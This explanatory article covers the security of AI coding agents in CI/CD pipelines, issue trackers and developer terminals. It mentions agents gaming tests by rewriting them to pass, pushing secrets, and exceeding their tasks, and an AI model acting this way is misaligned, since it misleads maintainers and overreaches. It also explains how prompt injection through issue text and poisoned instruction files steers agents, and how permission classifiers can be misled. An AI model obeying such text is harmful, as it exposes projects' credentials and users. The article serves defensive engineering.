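# Connecting AI coding agents to issue trackers, CI and deployment: the boundaries and approvals they need

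## How coding agents are connected to the software delivery pipeline

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits code, runs commands and calls other tools to finish a software task. Developers use them in their editors and terminals, and many projects also run them inside CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment), which automatically builds, tests, releases and deploys software. The delivery pipeline is the chain of systems that carries a change from the initial request to software in use. Engineers built it for people and fixed scripts. Like a script, an agent can run unattended, but its next command depends on what it has just read, including text from strangers, and it can misjudge the task.

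### One bug report, from ticket to production

When a user of a small open-source library reports that a function prints the wrong day in some time zones, the report goes into the project's issue tracker, a shared list of bugs and requests. An agent may act at this first stage. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated labeller from OpenAI's repository for Codex, the company's coding agent. For each new issue, the labeller put the title and body into a prompt, asked Codex to choose labels, and passed the answer to a script that attached them. Labels are low stakes, but the prompt included text written by whoever opened the issue.

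A maintainer then takes the ticket and opens the code in an editor or a terminal. An agent there works on the maintainer's machine, usually with the maintainer present, and can search the code, write a fix and run the tests. Some teams skip this step and assign the ticket to an agent, which returns a finished change.

Either way, the fix arrives as a pull request, a proposed code change that is open to review before anyone merges it. Opening the pull request starts the project's CI service, which runs the tests and may also start an agent as a reviewer. Microsoft's security researchers describe such an agent as reading the changed lines, title, description and comments, then posting its findings. In more ambitious setups, the same agent also edits files, creates commits and opens further pull requests from the CI machine.

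After the merge, a release job builds the library and uploads it to a package registry, from which other projects download it. If the project also runs a website, a deployment job signs in to a cloud account and replaces the running version, after approval if the team requires it. Wang and colleagues count release assistance among the tasks that projects now give to agents. A bad release is much more serious than a wrong label, which annoys a maintainer, because it reaches everyone who installs the library.

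### Events, jobs and credentials

GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service, illustrates how the automated part of the pipeline works. A workflow is a file in the repository that specifies which jobs to run and which events trigger them. Events include new issues, new comments, pushed commits and pull requests. A timer or a person can also start a workflow. A job is a series of steps that all run on the same machine, called a runner. GitHub's own runners are virtual machines that start fresh for each run, and organisations may supply their own machines. Each step either runs shell commands or calls an action, which is a packaged piece of automation, often written by someone else. Jobs run in parallel unless the workflow makes one wait for another. Steps within a job share the machine's files, so a test step can use the output of a build step.

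Most useful jobs need credentials, such as API keys or publishing tokens. Maintainers store these as secrets in the project's settings, and the workflow refers to them by name. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced plans to tie secrets to particular branches and workflows because it considered scoping them to a whole repository or organisation too broad. For cloud accounts, GitHub explains that a workflow can avoid a stored key by using OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. The workflow then gets a short-lived token directly from the cloud provider. A stolen token soon expires, but while the job runs, any program in it that can read the token can use it.

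GitHub also creates a credential automatically at the start of every job. The job can use this repository token, GITHUB_TOKEN, to read or change things on GitHub itself. The token is limited to the repository that holds the workflow, and it expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on a GitHub-hosted runner. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, the token can carry the same access as a person with write permission, and an automated attack can use a stolen token within a fraction of a second, so the expiry gives little protection.

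What an outsider can reach depends largely on the event that started the workflow. When someone proposes a change from a fork (their own copy of the repository), the ordinary pull-request event gives the job a read-only token and no secrets. Jobs started by new issues or comments have no such restriction. They can hold secrets and a token with write access, even though on a public project the text may come from a stranger. An agent that sorts tickets can therefore have weaker default protections than one that reviews outside code, though most people would guess the opposite.

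GitLab's *Migrate from GitHub Actions* describes close equivalents: a `.gitlab-ci.yml` file for the workflow, a `script` list for the steps and CI/CD variables for secrets. GitLab's job token also expires with the job but, according to GitLab's *CI/CD job token*, has the access level of whoever started the pipeline.

### The model, the harness and MCP

A coding agent consists of two pieces of software, a model and a harness, that fail in different ways. The model produces text, including requests to use tools. The harness turns that text into actions and enforces permissions. When the output includes a request to run the tests, the harness checks whether its settings allow the command. If they do, it runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

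In CI, the harness is usually packaged as an action. According to Microsoft, Anthropic's Claude Code Action reads the event that started the workflow, fetches the issue or pull request, builds the prompt, connects the tools and starts Claude inside the runner. The action also sets which tools Claude may use. The harness therefore gives the model the maintainer's instructions together with the text of the issue or pull request, which an outsider may have written.

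*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on real GitHub workflows and found that the model and the harness each affect whether an attack succeeds. Holding the model and workflow fixed, the study placed the same malicious instruction either in a pull request's description or in an instruction file, which is a repository file that the harness loads as guidance from the project's owners. Among seven models that were vulnerable to at least one file-based attack, the file succeeded where the description failed in ten of fourteen comparisons, and both routes worked in the other four. A model can refuse an instruction in a description, but the harness gives the file the owners' authority before the model processes it. Two further models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, still resisted both of the file attacks against them. The choice of model therefore matters, but upgrading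 the model without changing the harness addresses only part of the problem. Each attack was run only five times, so a model that resisted every run could still have a fair chance of failing on a later one.

A harness typically has built-in tools for files and shell commands. To reach other systems, it can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). Before that, a model without tools could only list steps for a person to carry out. The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a host application that manages several clients, each connected to exactly one server. The server may run on the same machine or as a remote service. For the time-zone bug, the agent's harness would be the host, one server might fetch the ticket from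 the tracker, and another might search the website's error logs.

Servers can offer data, prompt templates and tools, as they could in the previous version of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A tool call is a short structured message that names the tool and its arguments. For example, a post on the July 2026 release shows a call to a tool named "search" with the query "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool can also pause during a call to request a missing detail or a confirmation from the user. This works well in an editor, but an unattended CI job may have no user to answer, so any safeguard that relies on asking the user needs a replacement there.

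Each MCP connection can expand both what the agent reads and where it can write. A ticket server, for example, exposes the agent to text from people outside the project and, if it accepts changes, lets the agent write in tickets that other people will read.

### Why one trust domain suits scripts and not agents

By default, everything in a GitHub Actions job runs in one trust domain, which means each program on the machine can access roughly what every other program there can. *Under the hood*, GitHub's account of the design of its own agent workflows, defends this arrangement for fixed automation, where it makes parts easy to combine and keeps jobs fast. The defence is reasonable because a reviewer can read all the commands in advance. If a job builds a package in its second step and publishes it in its fifth, the reviewer can see that no command in the second step reads the publishing token,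 although that step could access it.

With an agent in the second step, that review stops working because the agent composes the commands during the run, using the repository's contents, the ticket and whatever else it reads. API keys for the model and for MCP servers are stored in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see. According to GitHub, an agent with a shell could also find credentials in SSH keys, workflow logs and the Linux system files that expose the state of running processes, among other places. It could then upload what it found or encode it in a public comment.

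Isbarov and colleagues found that the ordinary checkout step, which copies the repository onto the runner, also wrote the repository token into Git's local configuration file, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. A person reading the workflow may not notice this. Storing the token there is convenient for a script that later pushes a commit, but it also lets an agent in the same job print a working credential with one routine-looking Git command. They found this only by running real workflows, after three simpler attempts had failed because of the sandbox and network limits.

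In March 2026 GitHub acknowledged that its hosted runners allowed unrestricted outbound network access, and it planned a firewall for them. GitHub automatically removes known secrets from job logs but warns that this is not a true security boundary, since a command can defeat it by printing a secret in two pieces.

Each job can have its own machine, so the obvious place for a stronger boundary is between jobs. This boundary separates files and memory, but it does not by itself stop one job from influencing the next. The Codex labeller had one job that ran the agent and another that applied the labels, and the first passed the agent's answer to the second as ordinary data. Wang and colleagues call this pattern prompt-to-script, in which an outsider's words shape the agent's output and a plain script that never saw those words acts on it. A second job protects the project only if it checks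 the data it receives.

### An outsider's text, or the agent's own mistake

A connected agent can cause harm when an outsider steers it through text, or when it exceeds or misreads its task without any attacker involved.

An outsider can steer an agent through prompt injection, which means writing text that the agent takes as an instruction. A model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and has no reliable way to tell them apart. The person who files the time-zone bug could add a line telling the reader to run a certain command and post the output. A human maintainer would find that odd, but an agent might comply. Microsoft observed such attempts in public repositories, including one inside an HTML comment, which a browser hides when it displays the issue but which the model reads in the raw text. Older attacks on CI scripts had to include characters that a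 shell would accept as code. An injected prompt can be an ordinary English sentence, so filtering for suspicious characters does little to stop it.

Another attack, poisoned pipeline execution, predates coding agents. The attacker changes a file that the pipeline reads. For example, a pull request might alter a build script or test configuration without touching the workflow file. When CI runs the proposed version, the attacker's commands execute with the job's access. Pull requests from forks get a read-only token largely to contain this attack.

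Coding agents give attackers more files to poison. A harness may load instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md from the branch the agent is about to review, and these files don't need to contain code. Isbarov and colleagues call the resulting attack config-file injection. It uses the method of poisoned pipeline execution to achieve prompt injection. The usual defence, which keeps untrusted code away from powerful credentials, is weaker against this attack because the code that runs is the project's trusted agent, following instructions written by an outsider.

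Agents can also fail without an attacker, in ways that are more mundane and harder to count. An agent told to make the tests pass could rewrite the time-zone test to expect the wrong day. GitHub gives the examples of an agent that pushes a commit containing an API token and one that adds noisy comments to every open issue. Its engineers also warn that agents pursue their tasks by any means and know a surprising number of tricks. Isbarov and colleagues and Wang and colleagues studied attacks, so their results don't measure how often this kind of failure happens, and the thinner evidence doesn't mean it is rare.

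The two sources call for partly different controls. Screening outsiders' text does not stop an agent from misunderstanding its own maintainer. Limiting what a job can read, hold and change works in both cases, because the limits do not depend on why the agent went wrong. GitHub takes this approach and assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it should not. For similar reasons, Microsoft advises never combining untrusted input, sensitive access and the power to act externally in one workflow.

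### How many projects run agents in CI

In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched code on GitHub and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to the Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. Claude accounts for close to nine in ten of the combined total. However, a workflow file can be unused, or run only when a trusted maintainer requests it. The search also doesn't count developers who run the same agents in editors and terminals.

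Wang and colleagues instead searched for files that call any of roughly a thousand AI-assisted actions, and found 13,392 workflows in 10,792 repositories. That is less than half the later figure for Claude alone, so the count evidently depends heavily on the date and search method, and both figures are rough. The label "AI-assisted" is also loose. Of the 1,033 actions they could analyse, only 160 were agentic, meaning that the model could do things such as edit files or run commands; 572 used a language model in a more limited way, and 301 used none. These proportions can't be applied to the workflows, because a popular agent appears in thousands of files and an obscure one in a handful.

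The researchers confirmed 496 flaws in the 13,392 workflows, or fewer than four per hundred, that an outsider could exploit using only an issue, a pull request or a comment. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions had an explicit setting for who could start them, so the affected projects often had little help in restricting access.

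## Listing what an agent can read, hold and change

Before connecting an agent to anything, a team can work out the worst that one run could do. To do this, it needs a short written inventory of what the agent reads, which credentials it can reach and what it can change. Each task needs its own inventory, even when one product performs several tasks. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents that run on Kubernetes server clusters, recommends setting an agent's powers per task rather than per product. For example, Codex needs far less access to label tickets than to write fixes.

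### Six questions for the inventory

1. Who can start a run? Check the events that trigger the workflow, then any list of permitted users in the agent's own settings. Few AI-assisted actions offer such a list, and Wang and colleagues found one in only two of the ten most widely used. The Codex issue labeller did have the setting, but its maintainers had opened it to everyone, presumably because a labeller that ignores strangers would miss many of the issues it is there to sort.

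2. Whose text does the agent read? Include comments, branch names, commit messages, files in a proposed change and anything that arrives through an MCP server. The tool list alone won't settle this. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), a study of the risks of combining add-on "skills" for agents, treats untrusted content as a matter of how an attack arrives, not as a fixed capability of a tool. The same file reader is far riskier on a stranger's branch than on the maintainers' own code.

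3. Which credentials can it reach? List everything on the machine, including the automatic repository token, whether or not the task needs it. Record what each one permits and on whose behalf the agent uses it, because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential gets an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised.

4. What can it change? Go by the permissions of its token and tools, not by its prompt. A labeller whose instructions mention only labels may hold a token that can rewrite or close any issue.

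5. Where does its output go? Public comments and public logs matter most, since they can carry a secret out of the project.

6. Which later job, or which person, trusts that output? Follow the output until it reaches a fixed check or someone who will actually read it.

Powers that look modest individually can be risky in combination. In one public repository, a fork of a documentation project, Microsoft found a bot that responded to new issues and had three tools, which let it search the files, read them and open a pull request. Anyone able to open an issue could put text of their choosing into a proposed change without having write access.

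### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Simon Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A team can check its inventory for this combination. The attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it, collects the private data and sends it out through the external channel. The theft fails if any one condition is missing. Willison's example is GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests, so a single connection met all three conditions.

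Willison considers the external channel usually the easiest of the three to remove. That may be true of a chat assistant, but many CI agents exist to post in public, which requires an external channel such as a comment box.

He distrusts the alternative, filtering out malicious instructions. A filter that stops 95% of attacks fails by the standards of web security because an attacker can keep trying. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, cites a test in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, adapting their attacks as they went. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Newer models may resist better than those in this October 2025 test, but the results are good reason not to rely on a filter alone.

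Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. At a minimum, it needs a person's approval or another reliable check on its actions. Meta adapted the name from a 2019 guideline for the open-source browser project Chromium, which Willison quoted in *Chromium Docs* (2025). Under that guideline, code should combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

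Meta's conditions are broader than Willison's because they cover sensitive systems as well as private data, and any change as well as sending data out. For example, if a stranger's text leads an agent to delete a production database, the agent had all three of Meta's properties, but Willison's trifecta does not cover the case because no data has left.

The rule applies to a session, so an agent may also change configuration partway through. One of Meta's example agents starts with internet access but no access to internal systems, then permanently loses outside communication before it gains access to those systems. Another is an internal coding agent that can reach and change production systems. Since it already has two of the properties, Meta would filter everything it reads by author, and people would review any source the filter blocks by mistake.

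### What the two rules leave out

The trifecta's main gap, as Willison himself pointed out, is that it covers only data theft. Blue41, a security vendor, makes the same criticism and adds that modern agents also take actions with real side effects. Willison welcomed Meta's version for closing this gap, but objected that its original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data.

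Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive-access property covers any system that matters, so an agent without it could write freely only in a place like a tightly closed sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply resolves the problem with the rule but makes it much stricter than "pick two" sounds, because he counts a live repository or website as a sensitive system. By that definition, almost any CI agent that reads strangers' text and changes code or a website has all three properties, and needs a check between its decision and the change.

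Neither rule does much to prevent damage that involves no attacker. Meta lists agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve. The internal coding agent could satisfy the rule, reading only text written by trusted colleagues, and still misunderstand a ticket and break production. Meta also warns that a compliant design can fail when a user approves a warning without reading it.

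The harm an agent's mistake can do depends on how much the agent can change and whether anyone can undo it. A maintainer can remove a wrong label in seconds, but can't recall a bad release from the machines of people who have already installed it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends sending changes through pull requests where possible, so that people can review, trace and undo them. When a team lists what the agent can change, it can also note which changes are reversible.

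### One inventory for three agents

The table applies the six questions to three agents for the small open-source library with the time-zone bug. The setups are illustrative and deliberately grant slightly more access than the agents need, as first attempts often do.

| | Issue labeller | Pull-request reviewer | Release assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Anyone who opens an issue | Anyone who opens a pull request | A maintainer |
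| Whose text it reads | The person who opened the issue | The contributor, in code, description and comments | Every contributor to the release, in titles and descriptions |
| Credentials in reach | Model API key; token that can edit any issue | Model API key; token that can comment and push commits | Model API key; package publishing token |
| What it can change | Any issue | Comments and code | The package that users install |
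| Where its output goes | Labels on public issues | Public comments and new commits | Release notes and the package registry |
| Who or what trusts the output | Maintainers who sort by label | The maintainer who decides whether to merge | Everyone who installs the package |
| Likely harm from a plain mistake | A wrong label, easily undone | A missed bug or a bad commit, which a maintainer may catch | A broken release, hard to undo |
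| Capability to remove | Direct write access to issues | Permission to push commits | The publishing token |
| Usefulness lost | It can't ask for missing details or close duplicates | It can't apply its own suggested fixes | Each release waits for someone else to publish it |

All three agents start with every one of Meta's properties, including the labeller, whose job is trivial. The cheapest cut differs in each case.

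The labeller loses very little, because it can return its choice to a separate step that checks and applies it (a staged write). That step can accept only labels from a fixed list. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for agents that extend themselves, calculates how much such a list limits a bug report's influence. In its example, a fresh model with no files, credentials or network access reads the report and answers one question with one of three fixed words. The agent that acts on the report receives only that word, so each report has at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the agent. That bound assumes that the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more. By the same arithmetic, a labeller that picks one of sixteen labels passes on at most four bits. A stranger could still cause a wrong label, but could not get a command or a stolen key through. The protection disappears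 if the acting agent also reads the report.

The reviewer is harder to contain because its comments are free text. Even without permission to push, it holds a model key, reads a stranger's code and posts in public. It has all three properties until the team moves the key out of its reach. It could also persuade a maintainer that a bad change is sound, but without push access, at least a person has to act on its opinion before the code changes.

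For the release assistant, removing the publishing token is better than keeping it and supplying only notes that maintainers have written. The Rule of Two alone would permit the latter, which would shut out contributors' text but make the release notes thinner. With the token, the assistant could still publish the wrong version even without an attacker, and a release is very hard to take back.

### Two routes from an issue to an action

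The inventory's last question, about who trusts the output, is easy to neglect, but Wang and colleagues show why it matters. They use the name agentic workflow injection for a flaw in which an outsider's text enters an agent's prompt and can then influence, in two ways, what the workflow does with its own authority.

In prompt-to-agent injection, the agent does the damage by editing files, running commands or calling GitHub, while in prompt-to-script injection it only produces an answer that a later script acts on.

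In OpenAI's issue labeller for Codex, the issue text in the prompt could influence both how Codex used whatever tools it had and the answer that the second job turned into labels. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues print, the second job does not check those labels against a list of permitted ones.

Checking only part of a model's output can also fail. An official example workflow for Google's Gemini CLI Action sorted issues on a schedule, and the model returned both the labels and the number of the issue to change. The workflow validated the labels but not the number, so text in one issue could cause the labels on another to change. More than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or a close variant before Google fixed it. When an event on a single issue triggers the workflow, the script can take the issue number from the event instead of from the model's output.

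Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to put only the issue number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text through a restricted command. This keeps strangers' words out of the maintainers' instructions, but the agent still reads those words with the same powers. The powerless reader in *L3M* offers stronger protection when a fixed list of answers is enough.

### How TaintAWI finds these flaws

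To measure how common the problem is, Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a taint analysis tool that reads workflow files without running them. It marks data from untrusted sources, follows that data wherever it flows, and raises an alert if it reaches a sensitive operation.

The first step is to establish how each packaged action behaves. The researchers had a language model read the actions' files and record which inputs become prompts, which outputs the action's model writes, and whether the action can restrict who starts it. Two researchers checked 100 randomly chosen records and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They also reviewed the most widely used actions by hand.

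For each workflow, TaintAWI then builds a graph of how data moves between the triggering event, the steps, the jobs and the scripts. It marks fields that an outsider can write, such as issue titles, comments and branch names. If data from a marked field reaches the prompt of an action that can use tools, TaintAWI reports prompt-to-agent injection.

If marked data reaches any model's prompt, TaintAWI also marks the model's entire reply. Ordinary taint analysis follows copied data, but an outsider can influence a model's reply without any of their words appearing in it. TaintAWI then follows the marked reply and reports prompt-to-script injection if it reaches a script that can change something. With tracking through model replies switched off, TaintAWI covers 103 confirmed flaws instead of 496.

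Finally, TaintAWI discards any path that an outsider can't start, for example because the workflow runs only for maintainers. Without this check, it would have flagged 881 workflows instead of 519. A prompt instruction to ignore injected instructions does not count as a guard, since the model reads it in the same text as the attack.

### What the study found and what it could miss

TaintAWI produced 519 reports. Wang and colleagues reviewed them all by hand and judged 496 exploitable. Of these, 343 were previously unknown, and other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed. The researchers formally reported 85 cases to maintainers, who sent 26 replies and accepted or fixed 24 cases. The figure of 496 therefore rests mostly on the researchers' own careful judgement, under their own assumptions about attackers.

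An inventory that covers only agents would miss most of the flaws. Prompt-to-script injection appeared in 419 cases and prompt-to-agent injection in 103, with 26 showing both. GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns its text without giving it any tools, accounted for 393 cases. Only 795 of the 13,392 workflows used that action, so roughly half of them were exploitable if each case is one workflow. The Claude Code Action appeared in 5,212 workflows but only 13 cases. A likely reason for the difference is that the Claude action can restrict who starts it, while ai-inference has no such setting.

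Of the 519 reports, 93 came from projects that still had a copy of a flawed GitHub template for summarising new issues. The template inserted the model's answer directly into a shell command, where part of the answer could run as code. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but this did not update the copies already in projects.

TaintAWI may also report a path that would fail in practice because a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs. It can miss actions that the researchers had not catalogued, logic spread over several script files, and commands that a script assembles as it runs. To estimate what it had missed, the researchers sampled 400 alerts that four other tools had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real flaws. The other tools raised thousands of alerts, so the full number is probably higher, and the estimate leaves out any flaw that every tool overlooked.

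This kind of scan misses some of what belongs in an inventory. Text that an agent fetches during a run may leave no trace in the workflow file. The researchers list event fields and branch or commit details as untrusted sources, but not the instruction files in a contributor's branch, which Isbarov and colleagues used in their attacks. A search for outsiders' text also cannot find an agent that will misread its task. An agent in a developer's editor or terminal has no workflow file to scan, so the developer has to answer the same six questions from the harness's settings and whatever else is on the machine.

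## Setting permissions for agents in editors and terminals

When the maintainer of the time-zone library starts an agent in a terminal, the harness's settings limit it, not a workflow file. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, prompts and instruction files only shape what the model tries to do. Enforcing a ban on pushing code therefore takes a rule in the settings that denies it, not just a line in CLAUDE.md asking the agent never to push.

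### Four ways to decide whether a command runs

The simplest arrangement is for the harness to show each proposed command and wait for the user to approve or reject it. This can interrupt the user dozens of times in an afternoon.

A standing approval is a rule that lets matching actions run without another prompt, and developers often create one by clicking "don't ask again". The rule might cover a single test command, or every command that starts the Python interpreter. The broader rule amounts to approving everything, because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. Even a narrow rule usually matches only the text of the command, not the contents of the files it runs, so the approval still applies after the test files change.

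A harness can also send the proposed action to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks it. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent usually gets a reason and looks for another way to do the job.

The remaining option is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, processes and network the agent can reach. The harness then prompts the user for approval only when a command would exceed those limits.

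Current products mix all four. The table gives the settings for interactive use, with the date of the documentation.

| | Claude Code (October–November 2026) | Codex (June 2026) | Cursor (June–August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | A classifier reviews most commands; edits inside the project run freely | The agent acts freely in a sandbox and asks the user before leaving it | Allowlisted calls run, other shell commands use the sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest |
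| Shell sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On, with no network access | Used for supported shell commands |
| More manual control | Manual mode | A policy that asks before all but known-safe reads | Allowlist mode |
| Mode without checks | Bypass permissions | Full access | Run Everything |

The classifier was Cursor's default in June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation. Claude Code made it the default for individual and team plans in August, and Anthropic's November documentation lists it as the default for every plan. It was still optional in Codex in June.

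Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls the classifier a convenience, "not a security boundary", and advises people who want strict control to use an allowlist and approve all other calls themselves. However, the June documentation describes allowlists as best-effort guardrails too, so strict control depends on the person approving calls.

### What the agent inherits and what a sandbox takes away

Programs on a laptop share access, as they do on a CI runner, because operating systems generally grant access to accounts rather than to individual programs. An agent running under the developer's account can open every file the developer can, including the saved login for a cloud provider's command-line tool. On the maintainer's laptop, it might find the library's publishing token and the login for the project's website, neither of which it needs for a time-zone fix.

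An operating-system sandbox blocks some of this access for the commands an agent runs. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation.

The sandbox lets a command write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but by default the command can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. The sandbox also protects certain files within the project, such as shell startup files and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically). Otherwise a sandboxed command could edit one of these files, and the developer might later run it with full access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar protection in Codex, which makes the Git folder and its own settings folder read-only.

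The limits on a command also apply to every program it starts. A test script can't escape them by launching another program, and they still hold if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

A sandboxed command has no direct network access. Its traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against an allowlist that starts empty. The proxy normally checks only the hostname, not the encrypted contents, so allowing a broad destination such as github.com leaves a way to send data out.

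Anthropic argues that the file and network limits must be used together. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out a key it has read, and without file limits, it could alter the system to regain network access.

The Claude Code sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs at set moments) run outside it. If a developer blocks a key file in the sandbox settings, the built-in reading tool can still open the file unless a separate permission rule forbids it. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it by default.

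An agent may also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. If a standing approval matches that command, the agent reruns it without a prompt, which few developers would expect when they click "don't ask again". Settings can forbid these reruns and prevent the agent from starting without a sandbox. Running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine closes more of these gaps because it also confines the file tools and MCP servers.

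Claude Code can also mask a credential. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to approved hosts. This makes a token much harder to steal, but a mistaken command can still use it for anything the token permits at those hosts.

### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts are only useful if people read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

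These rates alone don't establish much about whether developers are paying attention. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, an attentive developer would accept 97 of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex doesn't get tired, yet it approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). A test of attention has to include commands that developers ought to refuse.

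Anthropic hired a research vendor to test whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is the most direct evidence for fatigue, although differences between the people who had short and long sessions could explain part of it.

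The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own code or credentials at risk. A developer with production access might check prompts more carefully, or even less carefully after months of harmless ones. Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made its classifier the default. The finding is plausible and the gap is very large, but someone without a competing product to promote should replicate it.

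Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

Users who tire of permission prompts also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff's configurations allowed every command beginning with "python", and that one configuration allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with all checks off.

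Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about design rather than danger, but a developer can at least judge a plan in a minute, which is often not possible with a long shell command in the middle of another task.

A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests without relying on a model's judgement. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval. With the automatic reviewer switched on, 713 of them went ahead. Codex found a safer route for four of the remaining seven and stopped to ask about three. The sandbox accounted for most of the reduction in approval requests here, but the ratios depend heavily on the setup.

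Cursor reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once.

### How a classifier decides, and what it misses

Anthropic designed its classifier to judge the agent's actions rather than its explanations. The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary, which might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of those calls, so hostile text in a web page or source file can't reach it through them. However, according to the November documentation, it does receive the project's CLAUDE.md, which in an unfamiliar repository was written by a stranger.

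In the March design, a quick check errs towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews whatever the quick one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the slower check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both checks could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

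In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user, so a better description of dangerous commands wouldn't help much. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

OpenAI reports similar strengths and weaknesses on synthetic tests. Its reviewer denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three serious categories, but 90.3% of cases in which the agent was merely overeager. Across all categories of injection, including deletion and data tampering, it denied 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. They also found during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a system) that an attacker could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They don't expect this kind of system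 to provide firm guarantees.

Defaults can change as well. In March, Anthropic said its classifier would block pushes directly to the main branch. By November, according to the documentation, the classifier allowed pushes to any ordinary branch of the current repository, including the default branch, subject to checks on the content. A developer who relied on the old behaviour would need an explicit rule requiring approval for each push.

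A deny rule in the settings applies in every mode. Telling the agent "don't push" in conversation is not enough, because the classifier applies that instruction only while it is in the context, and the harness may drop it when condensing a long conversation.

### When the visible command hides what will run

A developer can read a permission prompt carefully and still approve something harmful. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a demonstration that Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) published in June 2026. 0DIN built a repository with normal-looking setup instructions and no malicious code. An agent following the instructions hit an expected error and ran the suggested setup step, which fetched the harmful part from outside the repository as it ran. This gave the attacker interactive access to the machine with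 the developer's privileges.

A person checking this prompt would have seen an ordinary setup step, and a scanner would have found nothing in the repository because the harmful part wasn't there. A command's text often names only the first program in a chain, and each program can run another or download more code.

0DIN recommends that agents show the code a command will execute. That would help with scripts already on the disk, but a harness can't display code that the command fetches while running. Anthropic's classifier has a related limit. It can check a script that the agent wrote, because the text appears in the agent's tool calls, but it doesn't receive the contents of a script that came with the repository and that the agent only read.

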